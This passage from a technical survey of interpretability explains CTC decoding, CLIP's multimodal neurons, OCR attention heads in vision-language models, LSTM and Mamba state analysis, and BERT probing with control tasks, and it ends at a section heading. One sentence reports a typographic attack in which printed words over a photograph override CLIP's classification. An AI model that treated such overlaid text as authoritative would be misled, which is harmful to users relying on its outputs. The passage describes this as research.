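Here π is a sequence with one label per column, and $y_t(\pi_t)$ is the probability of its label at column *t*. Training raises this sum for the correct word, so nobody has to mark where each letter is in the training images. Training also doesn't require the peak for a letter to sit exactly above that letter, so the peaks in the strip may not show exactly where the letters are.

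Choosing the most probable label in each column may not give the most probable word. Suppose there are two columns, and in each the blank ("-") has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. The rule picks two blanks and returns an empty result, which has a probability of 0.36. But "aa", "a-" and "-a" all reduce to "a", with a total probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Shi and colleagues use the rule anyway because there is no practical way to find the most probable word exactly.

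When they have a list of candidate words, they can avoid this problem by calculating the full sum for each word. On one benchmark, a list of 50 words per image raised accuracy from 78.2% to 97.6%. The list is outside the network, so visualising neurons could not explain that improvement.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

CRNN only has to output the right characters, so it can recognise the word "lemon" without representing what a lemon is. CLIP, which Görgün and colleagues used to check their pictures, learned to match images with captions, and knowing what a written word means helps with that task. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the image half of CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. They call these neurons multimodal, after the neuroscience finding that some human neurons respond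 to photographs of a person, drawings of them and an image of their name.

One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the printed word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". To find such neurons, researchers used optimised pictures and top examples. They also turned English words into images to see which ones activated each neuron most. This method searches over words without needing embeddings.

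An optimised picture for a neuron like this can contain lettering. Fortune (2021) reported that the picture for a "gold" neuron would show shiny yellow objects like coins together with the word "gold". A person can recognise both the objects and the word at a glance, but in the optimised picture for a recurrent neuron in CRNN, they would have to separate a letter from its surroundings.

The team checked 50 neurons in the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. A few neurons respond to spelling more than meaning. How strongly an "-ing" detector responds depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to produce "-ing", and the detector works at different font sizes and on rotated text.

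Goh and colleagues had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why. For one neuron, which responds to Donald Trump, they hand-sorted about 650 images from different levels of activation, as Cammarata had done for a curve detector. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to him, but at lower levels the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence.

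Text placed over a photograph can influence CLIP's classification more than the object in it. When researchers put the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

### Which attention heads read text in an image

Today's vision-language models, which answer questions about images or transcribe them, connect an image network to a language model. The language model receives the image network's output for each patch of the picture in the same sequence as its text tokens. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons in such a language model that respond to particular image content, and changing them could remove concepts from captions. Research on how these models read text in images has focused on attention heads instead. For each token the model outputs, researchers can draw a head's attention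 weights as a map over the image, which restores some of the alignment between text and image that CRNN gets from its columns.

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, looked for heads that attend to the relevant text in an image as the model writes the answer. They printed long passages as images, hid an answer in them and recorded which patches contained it. A head scored a hit if the model wrote a correct token while that head's strongest attention was on one of those patches. The researchers classed a head as an OCR head if it scored above 0.1 on average and in at least a tenth of 1,200 trials.

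Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, extended the method to full transcription. They used three models built for OCR and required attention to land on the characters the model was transcribing at that moment. Both teams then disabled the 20 highest-scoring heads and compared the damage with that from disabling 20 random heads.

| Study | Model | Measure | Intact | Top 20 heads disabled | 20 random heads disabled |
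|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | document questions, score out of 100 | 76.3 | 59.7 | 75.1 |
| Baek and colleagues | InternVL2-8B | document questions, score out of 100 | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.3 |
| Huangfu and colleagues | GLM-OCR | transcription errors per 100 characters | 3.3 | 33.7 | 8.6 |
| Huangfu and colleagues | MinerU2.5 | transcription errors per 100 characters | 2.7 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
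| Huangfu and colleagues | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | transcription errors per 100 characters | 2.1 | 62.1 | 2.3 |

Removing the chosen heads hurts performance much more than removing random ones, though the difference varies a lot. Without them, MinerU2.5 still transcribed plain text fairly well, but its score on tables fell from 0.977 to 0.512.

The two teams disagree about whether these heads are specific to images. Language models have retrieval heads, which find a passage earlier in a text and copy from it. Baek and colleagues conclude that OCR heads are distinct from retrieval heads. But Huangfu and colleagues found that, for each OCR task in Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

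Part of the disagreement comes from how overlap is measured. Baek and colleagues divided the number of heads in both groups by the number in at least one, and got 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B. If the groups were the same size, they would share about half their heads, which would not be a clean separation. Disabling the retrieval heads also lowered this model's score on document questions by 9.2 points. In InternVL2-8B, the overlap was only 0.133, and disabling 20 retrieval heads did no more damage to document questions than disabling random ones. Huangfu and colleagues didn't test InternVL2-8B, so the answer may differ between models.

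The researchers did test what the shared heads carry. They made pairs of images that differ in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". While the model processed the first image, they kept the heads' attention weights fixed but replaced the information the heads picked up at the digit with information from the second image. Here, the model's score for "8" minus its score for "3" rose from −11.875 to −6.750. Across 184 text pairs, the average shift was 4.476, compared with 0.658 for random heads and 0.004 when the replaced information came from an unrelated part of the image. The heads therefore carry the character's identity, but they can't be the only route for that information, because the model still preferred the original character.

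### Heads that read also name objects

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) chose heads by what the heads write into the hidden state instead of where they attend. They printed random words on photographs, converted each head's output directly into next-token probabilities, and ranked the heads by the probability each gave the printed word. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with its average, all four models tested lost the ability to transcribe words. Doing the same to random heads from late layers had less effect.

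These heads do more than help with reading. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, two of the top heads attended to a subtitle when the model was asked for a transcription and to a mouse when it was asked which animal was in the picture. Huangfu and colleagues found that disabling their shared heads barely affected answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. The two results are compatible if the heads help to produce a name, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't require a name.

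The effect of disabling heads depends heavily on how researchers choose them. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, ranked the 720 heads of Qwen3-VL-4B by how much more they attend to text than to background. Disabling the top 93, or 13%, reduced accuracy at reading text by only 8.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for random heads. A head can attend to lettering without passing on its content, though the tasks and models also differ from those of Feucht and colleagues. Huangfu and colleagues used a stricter test, selecting heads that attend to the exact characters the model is writing, and found heads with much larger effects.

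Steinberg and Gal got a much bigger effect by changing the hidden state directly. They compared the model's activations on photographs with its activations on copies with the text erased, and found the main directions in which the activations differ. Removing those directions from one layer lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by up to 69.6 points. But the method doesn't always isolate reading. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing a single direction from an early layer also cut accuracy at spatial reasoning from 69.2% to 25.0%.

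An attention map for a single head can also make that head look more important than it is. As MinerU2.5 transcribed the word "eleven", one head directed 35.8% of its attention within the image to the patches containing that word. When Huangfu and colleagues disabled this head alone, only spacing and notation changed in their examples, but when they disabled the top 20 heads together, the model wrote "twelve" instead.

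## Recurrent networks: neurons that depend on what came before

A recurrent neuron in the text recogniser CRNN can depend on at most 25 columns of an image. In a recurrent network that processes a novel or a computer program one character at a time, an activation can depend on text hundreds of characters back. Researchers can still search for a text that activates such a neuron strongly, but the neuron's behaviour unfolds over time. Something switches it on, it holds its value for a while, and something resets it. Most work on these networks therefore follows a neuron's activation through real text.

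### How an LSTM cell holds a value

A plain recurrent network overwrites its hidden state at every step, which makes it hard to keep anything for long. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds memory cells that can keep their values. Each cell is a single number that changes according to the rule

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t$$

The new value $c_t$ is a share of the old value plus a share of a candidate value $g_t$, which lies between −1 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the share of the old value, and the input gate $i_t$ sets the share of the candidate. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Despite its name, the forget gate keeps all of the old value when it is 1 and erases it when it is 0. The network calculates the gates and the candidate from the current input and the previous hidden state. An output gate $o_t$ then sets how much of the cell appears in the new hidden state, $h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$,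 where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li say in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) that it is easy to write down weights that make a cell keep track of quotation marks. The table shows the value of such a cell, starting at 0, as it reads the string *a "hi" b*. The values are illustrative.

| Character | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
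|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.98 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| space | 0.98 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| " | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| h | 0.98 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.93 |
| i | 0.98 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| " | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| space | 0.98 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.98 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The same character can switch the cell on the first time and off the second because the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, which changes once a quotation is open. The "h" does not cause the value of 0.93 next to it. An "h" before the quotation would have left the cell at 0.

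An algorithm that searches for the text giving this cell its highest value at the last character will probably return something with one quotation mark near the end. That shows what switches the cell on but not what resets it, because the search rejects any text that ends just after a reset, when the activation is low. The optimised text also doesn't show how long the cell holds its value. With a forget gate of 0.98, about 13% of the value is left after 100 characters, and with 0.999 about 90% is left. Only the second cell could keep track of a long speech, but both could have the same optimised text.

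A reset also leaves the gradient with little information about earlier text. Through the cell, the effect of an earlier value on a later one is the product of all the forget gates in between. At the "b", that product includes the 0.02 from the closing quotation mark, so the gradient carries very little information about anything before the mark.

### Text coloured by activation

Writing weights by hand doesn't show that training would produce such a cell. To find out, Karpathy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). They used plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM), with one to three layers and at several sizes.

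To see what a cell does, they ran text through the network and coloured each character by tanh(*c*), from red for −1 to blue for +1. This is like the activation strip described for CRNN, except that each value belongs to exactly one character. A quotation cell appears as blocks of one colour that begin and end at quotation marks, so a reader can easily see when it switches on, how long it stays on and what resets it.

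They found a cell like that, and it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the gradient had reached back only 100 characters during training. They suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. Another cell tracked line length in the novel, starting high after each line break and falling slowly until the next. In the kernel code, one cell was active inside the brackets after "if", one inside comments and strings, and one became more active as the indentation got deeper.

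Karpathy described more examples in a blog post from the same year. One neuron in a network trained on Wikipedia pages was active inside the double square brackets that mark links. It came on only after the second opening bracket, so it depended on a count as well as on the current character. He estimated that about 5% of neurons had learned something interesting and interpretable, but the estimate is informal, and he picked the examples because they looked interesting. He also warned that such interpretations are somewhat "hand-wavy", since the hidden state is large and spreads most of its information over many neurons.

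Karpathy and colleagues also tested memory more systematically by comparing their networks with a 20-gram model, which uses counts from the training text to predict each character from the previous 20. The best recurrent network had a cross-entropy of 1.077 on the novel, compared with 1.195 for the 20-gram model (lower is better). This is weak evidence by itself, because the 20-gram model used a method designed for words.

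A closing brace in the kernel code is more informative, because its opening brace may be tens or hundreds of characters back. When the opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM gave the closing brace only a slightly higher probability than the 20-gram model did. Beyond that distance, the 20-gram model could no longer use the opening brace, and the LSTM had a clear advantage. This advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

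Its memory was selective, though. If the LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it almost always failed in nearly the same way the second time. These tests measure the whole network, and their results are consistent with the bracket and quotation cells storing the memory, but Karpathy and colleagues didn't change those cells to see whether the predictions got worse.

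### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) changed the value of a neuron. They trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. The training data did not label reviews as positive or negative.

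They then ran labelled reviews through the finished network, took the final values of all 4,096 cells, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier gave each cell a weight, and a penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful cells towards zero. When they checked which cells contributed most, they found a single cell that corresponded to sentiment.

On film reviews from IMDB, this cell's final values formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A single threshold on the cell classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 cells raised this to 92.88%, and the best system at the time reached 94.09%. Radford and colleagues also coloured six reviews by the cell's value, as Karpathy and colleagues had done, and the colour changed as the opinion in the text changed. They chose the six at random, but from 100 reviews with especially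 high contrast.

They conclude that the value of one cell holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network keeps. The comparison shows only that the other 4,095 cells add hardly anything once that value is known. They might still contain copies of the same information. Training the classifier again without the sentiment cell would test that.

The network can also write reviews by repeatedly choosing a next byte and taking it as input. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment cell at +1 or −1 while the network wrote. At +1, the reviews were full of phrases like "Best hammock ever!" At −1, they were mostly complaints, although one began by calling the product a "Great little item". The researchers suggest that this happened because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Even so, the experiment shows that the cell influences what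 the network writes, which coloured text alone can't establish.

The cell's final value doesn't always summarise the whole text. On longer Yelp reviews of businesses, the network's accuracy barely improved after about ten labelled examples, even with many thousands more. Radford and colleagues think this is partly because the network focuses on the last few sentences. How long a cell holds its value matters here too, and the coloured text shows this, while an optimised text would not.

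It is unclear why sentiment ended up in a single cell. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates may encourage this because the gates act on each cell separately. Ferrando and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting single feedforward neurons in transformers to have their own meanings.

### Why the maximum reveals so little

The sentiment cell is informative at both extremes. Searching only for its highest value would find praise but would not show that −1 means criticism rather than the absence of praise. Searching for its lowest value as well would show this, but would not solve the problem of saturation.

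An activation is saturated when it is so close to its limit that further changes in its input hardly affect it. The tanh of a cell value of 3 is 0.995, and the tanh of 6 is 0.99999. A quotation cell can be that close to 1 throughout every quotation in a novel. Ranking characters by activation would then produce thousands of near-ties, and the top examples would depend on differences too small to mean anything. The gradient also becomes very small, since the slope of tanh at 3 is about 1% of its slope at 0.

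Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was saturated, which they defined as below 0.1 or above 0.9. No forget gate was below 0.1 almost all the time, but several were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells could keep information for a long time. However, a gate that stayed at exactly 0.9 would leave only 12% of a cell's value after 20 characters, so this measure alone doesn't show whether a cell keeps information for the length of a phrase or a page.

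### Searching for patterns of cells

The places where a saturated cell switches on and off are more informative than its highest value. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that searches for such patterns across many cells at once.

A user selects a few words, for example "a little prince", and a threshold such as 0.3. The tool lists every cell whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the selection. The user can also require the cells to be below the threshold just before the phrase, just after it, or both. This filters out cells that are on for the entire paragraph, leaving those that switch on and off with the phrase.

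The tool then searches the dataset for other passages where the same cells are on. It ranks them by how many of the selected cells are on, and breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer additional cells on. If the user's phrase switches on cells 3, 17 and 40, a passage with exactly those three ranks above one that also has cell 52, and both rank above a passage with only 3 and 17. The user reads the top 50 matches and tries to work out what they have in common.

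Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, up to four levels deep. When they selected the beginning of a passage at the fourth level, several cells appeared to respond to that level, and the matches were other passages at the same depth. They then used an LSTM with 650 hidden states per layer, trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, which began with different words and varied in length. Selecting the start of a verb phrase returned verb phrases.

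The tool finds examples that fit a guess, so a few good matches could easily mislead a user. As a separate check, Strobelt and colleagues recorded which cells were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data, then plotted the results in two dimensions. The noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups, even though the network had only learned to predict words.

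Single cells were rarely meaningful in text, except for some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas. This agrees with Karpathy's low estimate and suggests that the famous examples come from the part of language most like code. Single cells were easier to understand in a network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. Text evidently has less of this regular structure, so more of its patterns involve groups of cells. Large groups are hard to display, and Strobelt and colleagues say that networks with more than 500 hidden states are difficult to analyse as a whole.

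### Measuring what a missing word changes

Coloured text and LSTMVis show when cells are active, but not which earlier words are responsible. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, measured this by deleting words. Their caption network had a visual GRU and a word-predicting GRU, the same design as the network Poerner and colleagues later searched.

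Their omission score compares the hidden state at the end of the full sentence *S* with the hidden state at the end of the same sentence without word *i*:

$$\text{omission}(i,S)=1-\cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\,h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

If the full sentence ends in the state (3, 4) and removing "the" changes that to (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the score is 0.04. If removing "dog" changes it to (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 1.

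In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score in the visual GRU. With the full caption, the photograph that best matched the network's prediction showed a pizza on a plate. When "pizza" was removed, the best match was a photograph of a table with dishes that looked like salad. Across the dataset, the visual GRU depended mostly on nouns, while the scores in the word-predicting GRU were more evenly spread and relatively higher for grammatical words such as "to" and "the".

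Words generally scored high when they named the subject of a sentence, but the same words scored low as the second item in a pair joined by "and". The visual GRU also gave extra weight to words at the beginning of a caption, where the main object usually appears. A list of the words that activate a neuron most would not show these effects of grammatical role and word order.

The score describes the whole hidden state, but the same deletion can test a single cell. In the string *a "hi" b*, deleting the "h" would leave the quotation cell's final value at about 0.02. Deleting the opening quotation mark would raise it to about 0.91, because the closing mark would then switch the cell on. The cell's final value therefore depends on a character several positions back. But deleting a word can produce a sentence unlike any in the training data, such as "the black is running", which makes it hard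 to tell how much of the change is due to the word's importance and how much to the broken sentence.

Kádár and colleagues also collected top examples for individual neurons. One neuron in the word-predicting GRU responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of movement, as in "other cars driving". Another, in the visual GRU, responded to foods that appear together. In one caption, its activation was modest at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose at "plate" and was highest at "potatoes". A top example that showed only "potatoes" would hide the effect of "broccoli". They plotted only captions in which the neuron's activation was in its highest tenth, so the plots don't show how it behaves in other captions.

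### Mamba and other state-space models

Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs for language, but newer recurrent designs have revived the question of how to interpret a state that changes over time. The best known is Mamba, a state-space model. One entry *H* of its state changes according to a rule much like the LSTM's:

$$H_t=e^{\Delta_tA}\,H_{t-1}+\Delta_tB_t\,x_t$$

*A* is negative, so the first factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the forget gate. The term $\Delta_tB_t$ acts as the input gate and $x_t$ as the candidate. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains that earlier state-space models used the same update at every step, whereas Mamba's step size Δ depends on the input. If *A* is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and adds very little of the new input, while a step size of 3 keeps 5% and adds a lot.

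Unlike an LSTM's gates, these factors don't depend on the layer's own previous state. The quotation cell from the table therefore wouldn't work in this form, because two identical quotation marks would have the same effect. Something else would have to distinguish them, such as an earlier layer or the short convolution in each Mamba layer. The convolution takes in the preceding tokens, so it might detect the space before an opening mark.

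In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba, and two of them also on RWKV, another recurrent language model. All three worked to some degree. Small trained translators could turn a middle layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token, and the predictions improved in later layers, as they do in transformers. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, could often recover the right answer from a Mamba model that the researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts.

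The third method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour. It was somewhat weaker in recurrent models than in transformers. The largest change it made to the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a similar transformer trained on the same data. But in recurrent models, researchers can also steer the recurrent state directly. Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state only once, at the end of a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French, whereas the usual method has to add its numbers at every token. Steering both the hidden and recurrent states had slightly more effect than steering one, but less than the two effects added together.

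These methods carry over easily because they act on the hidden state that passes from layer to layer, which Mamba and RWKV build up by successive additions, as transformers do. Methods that use attention weights need more work because Mamba has none, but unrolling its update gives numbers that play much the same role. If a token adds 1 to an entry of the recurrent state and the next three steps each keep 90%, its remaining contribution is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. *Towards Universality* (2024) cites earlier work which found that Mamba implicitly attends to previous tokens. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts a transformer method that blocks the flow of information between chosen tokens. It finds that factual information flows in partly similar ways in Mamba and transformers, with some differences even among Mamba models.

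Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, also works on recurrent networks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied it to a small Mamba model with 130 million parameters, trained further to match nested brackets and to tell whether a count is odd or even. The researchers ran the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copied one layer's output at the answer position from the clean run into the corrupted run. This restored about 98% of the lost score for the right answer in both tasks. But they copied it just before the last layer, when the model had already gathered the information for its answer at that position, so the result doesn't show how the count or the open brackets had travelled through the recurrent state.

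Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to find sparse features in Mamba, but fewer are available than for transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) had to train its own for Mamba, but could download one for the transformer Pythia. The paper acknowledges that this complicates any comparison, because the Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 features and the Pythia one had 32,768.

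The recurrent state remains the least understood part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists as open questions how recurrent models store and update information in it, whether several features share the same numbers, and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Displaying the state also takes extra work. The fast code that runs Mamba-2 doesn't make the state at each step available, so *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) records the inputs to each update and recalculates the states afterwards, with errors of about two parts in a million. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state instead of the hidden state between layers.

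## Question answering: probes, attention and attribution instead of pictures

BERT, the transformer in which Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that encode single words, can learn to answer a question by marking the answer in a passage. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The correct answer, "detention", appears in the first sentence of the passage, which describes it as one of the most common punishments in schools in several countries, including these two. The rest of the passage describes what happens during detention.

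BERT processes the question and the passage as one sequence of tokens. Its attention heads can use both earlier and later tokens, so every hidden state in the passage can contain information about the question, and vice versa. After the last layer, a small added output layer gives each token one score as the start of the answer and another as the end.

### Why a neuron's preferred text says little here

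Another example comes from bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles. In one passage, wolves are afraid of cats, mice are afraid of sheep, Emily is a wolf and Jessica is a mouse. The sentence about wolves is essential for answering what Emily is afraid of (cats), but irrelevant when the question about the same passage is what Jessica is afraid of (sheep).

A simple neuron shows what this does to input optimisation. Suppose two numbers describe what the question asks for, $q=(q_1,q_2)$, two more describe a word in the passage, $p=(p_1,p_2)$, and the neuron measures how well they match:

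$$a=q_1p_1+q_2p_2$$

The gradient with respect to the word is the question itself, $(q_1,q_2)$. If (1, 0) stands for punishments and (0, 1) for places, the word vector of length 1 that activates the neuron most is a punishment for the first question and a place for the second. A search that can change both the question and the word may return any matching pair, since they all have an activation of 1. Someone who sees "punishment" next to "detention", in either the search result or the top examples, could easily conclude that the neuron responds to school discipline.

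Researchers have therefore mostly asked other questions about text networks. They train probes to find out what information each layer contains, draw attention maps to see which words a network combines, and use attribution to estimate how much each word contributed to a particular answer.

### What probes find in BERT's layers

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, while the network's own weights stay unchanged. Van Aken and colleagues trained one to recognise supporting facts, the sentences a reader needs to answer the question. They ran each question and passage through BERT, took the hidden states of one sentence's tokens at one layer and combined them into a fixed-length list of numbers. The probe, a two-layer classifier, then predicted from this list whether the sentence was a supporting fact. In the detention passage, the right label is "yes" for the first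 sentence and "no" for the others. Training a separate probe on each layer shows where in the network this information becomes easy to read.

Four more probes predicted what kind of thing a name refers to, whether two expressions refer to the same thing, how two things are related, and what type of answer a question requires. Van Aken and colleagues also mapped individual examples by reducing each token's hidden state to two numbers and plotting it as a point, so that tokens with similar states appear close together.

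| Part of the network | Tokens close together in the detention example | What the probes find |
|---|---|---|
| early layers | words about school; names of countries | low scores on most tasks |
| middle layers | "detention", "schools" and the countries that use it | kinds of things become readable first, then shared references and relations |
| later layers | the question and the sentence that answers it | supporting facts become easier to recognise |
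| last layers | most of the passage, with "detention" apart from it | scores for general language tasks fall |

These maps are as quick to read as a picture of fur, but they show how a network processes one example and don't explain any single neuron. They also reduce each hidden state to two numbers, which leaves out most of it. Van Aken and colleagues checked the maps by clustering the full states, and the clusters agreed with the maps.

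The probes also help explain failures. On a shortened version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several places, BERT scored 56.8, below an older system's 66.0. The probe for supporting facts also did badly on this network, giving every sentence the same label in the first five layers. This suggests that the network had trouble picking out the relevant sentences. In a separate example, BERT wrongly answered "lectures", and the map showed the question next to the wrong sentence.

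Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, used integrated gradients, an attribution method explained below, to work out what each layer does. They found that the early layers mainly process how the question and passage interact, whereas van Aken and colleagues found the clearest matching in later layers. Both findings may be right, because early layers can begin to compare the two texts well before the result is in a form that a small classifier can detect.

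### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe itself learned from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb.

According to this 2025 paper, the probe may have memorised which label goes with the word, without using any information the network has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

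Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. "Detention" might always count as a verb and "requires" always as a noun. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is

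$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe labels 90 of 100 test words correctly on the real task and 85 on the control task. Its selectivity is 5 points, so memorising could explain most of its success. A second probe labels 88 correctly on the real task and 50 on the control task. It is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity of 38 points is much better evidence that the network represents grammar.

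Hewitt and Liang found almost this contrast in ELMo, a recurrent language model. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 parts of speech. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

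Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify individual words and so memorise their labels.

This matters for the results on BERT, because van Aken and colleagues used two-layer probes and reported no control tasks. Their probe for supporting facts can't succeed by memorising words, since "detention" may be in a relevant sentence for one question and an irrelevant one for another. But it could learn that answers are often in a particular part of the passage. The maps show that BERT's hidden states keep information about position even in late layers, and in one map of layer 7 tokens are grouped by sentence.

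Controls can also test whether a probe relies on position. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will help recover the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that uses only position should do equally well with the shuffled labels. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

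*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If a hidden state clearly identifies a word, it already contains most of what a probe needs to look up that word's label. The paper tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on random labels. That score made the probe look like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends control tasks in 2026.

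Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 7) and the network's answer depends only on the first number. A probe can read the 7 without error, but changing the 7 would never change the answer. Something similar may happen in BERT, which lost only part of its information about question types after training on bAbI, where the type of question hardly matters. To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to change the activations, for example by activation patching, and see what happens to the output.

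### What attention maps show

An attention map colours each word by the weight it receives from an attention head. In an example from *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the passage contains the sentence "John travelled to the garden", and "garden" receives the greatest weight. That weight alone does not show that the network gave its answer because of the word.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The network reads the passage in both directions. Comparing the hidden state $h_t$ at each word with a summary of the question gives the attention weight $\alpha_t$, and the network bases its answer on the weighted average

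$$h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_th_t$$

If the attention weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with how much the output changed when they deleted that word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.20 means the rankings agree on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

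The table gives the average τ for the question-answering datasets. The CNN dataset consists of news articles, and the three bAbI tasks require one, two and three supporting facts. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging.

| Dataset | Recurrent, attention and gradient | Recurrent, attention and deletion | Simpler network, attention and gradient |
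|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Agreement is weak for the recurrent network and much stronger for the simpler one. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a recurrent network's hidden state at one word can contain information from all the others. The map colours a word, but the weight belongs to a state that may be largely about its neighbours. (The recurrent network answered only 48% of the two-fact questions correctly, so some of its odd attention may simply be the behaviour of a poor network.)

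They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found very different weights that emphasised "was" instead, yet the network's output stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For many examples in their datasets, they found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but barely changed the output.

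This can happen because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the states at "detention" and at the next word would each give the right answer a score of 0.9 on its own, because the network has carried the information along. The score is then 0.9 however the weight is divided between them.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

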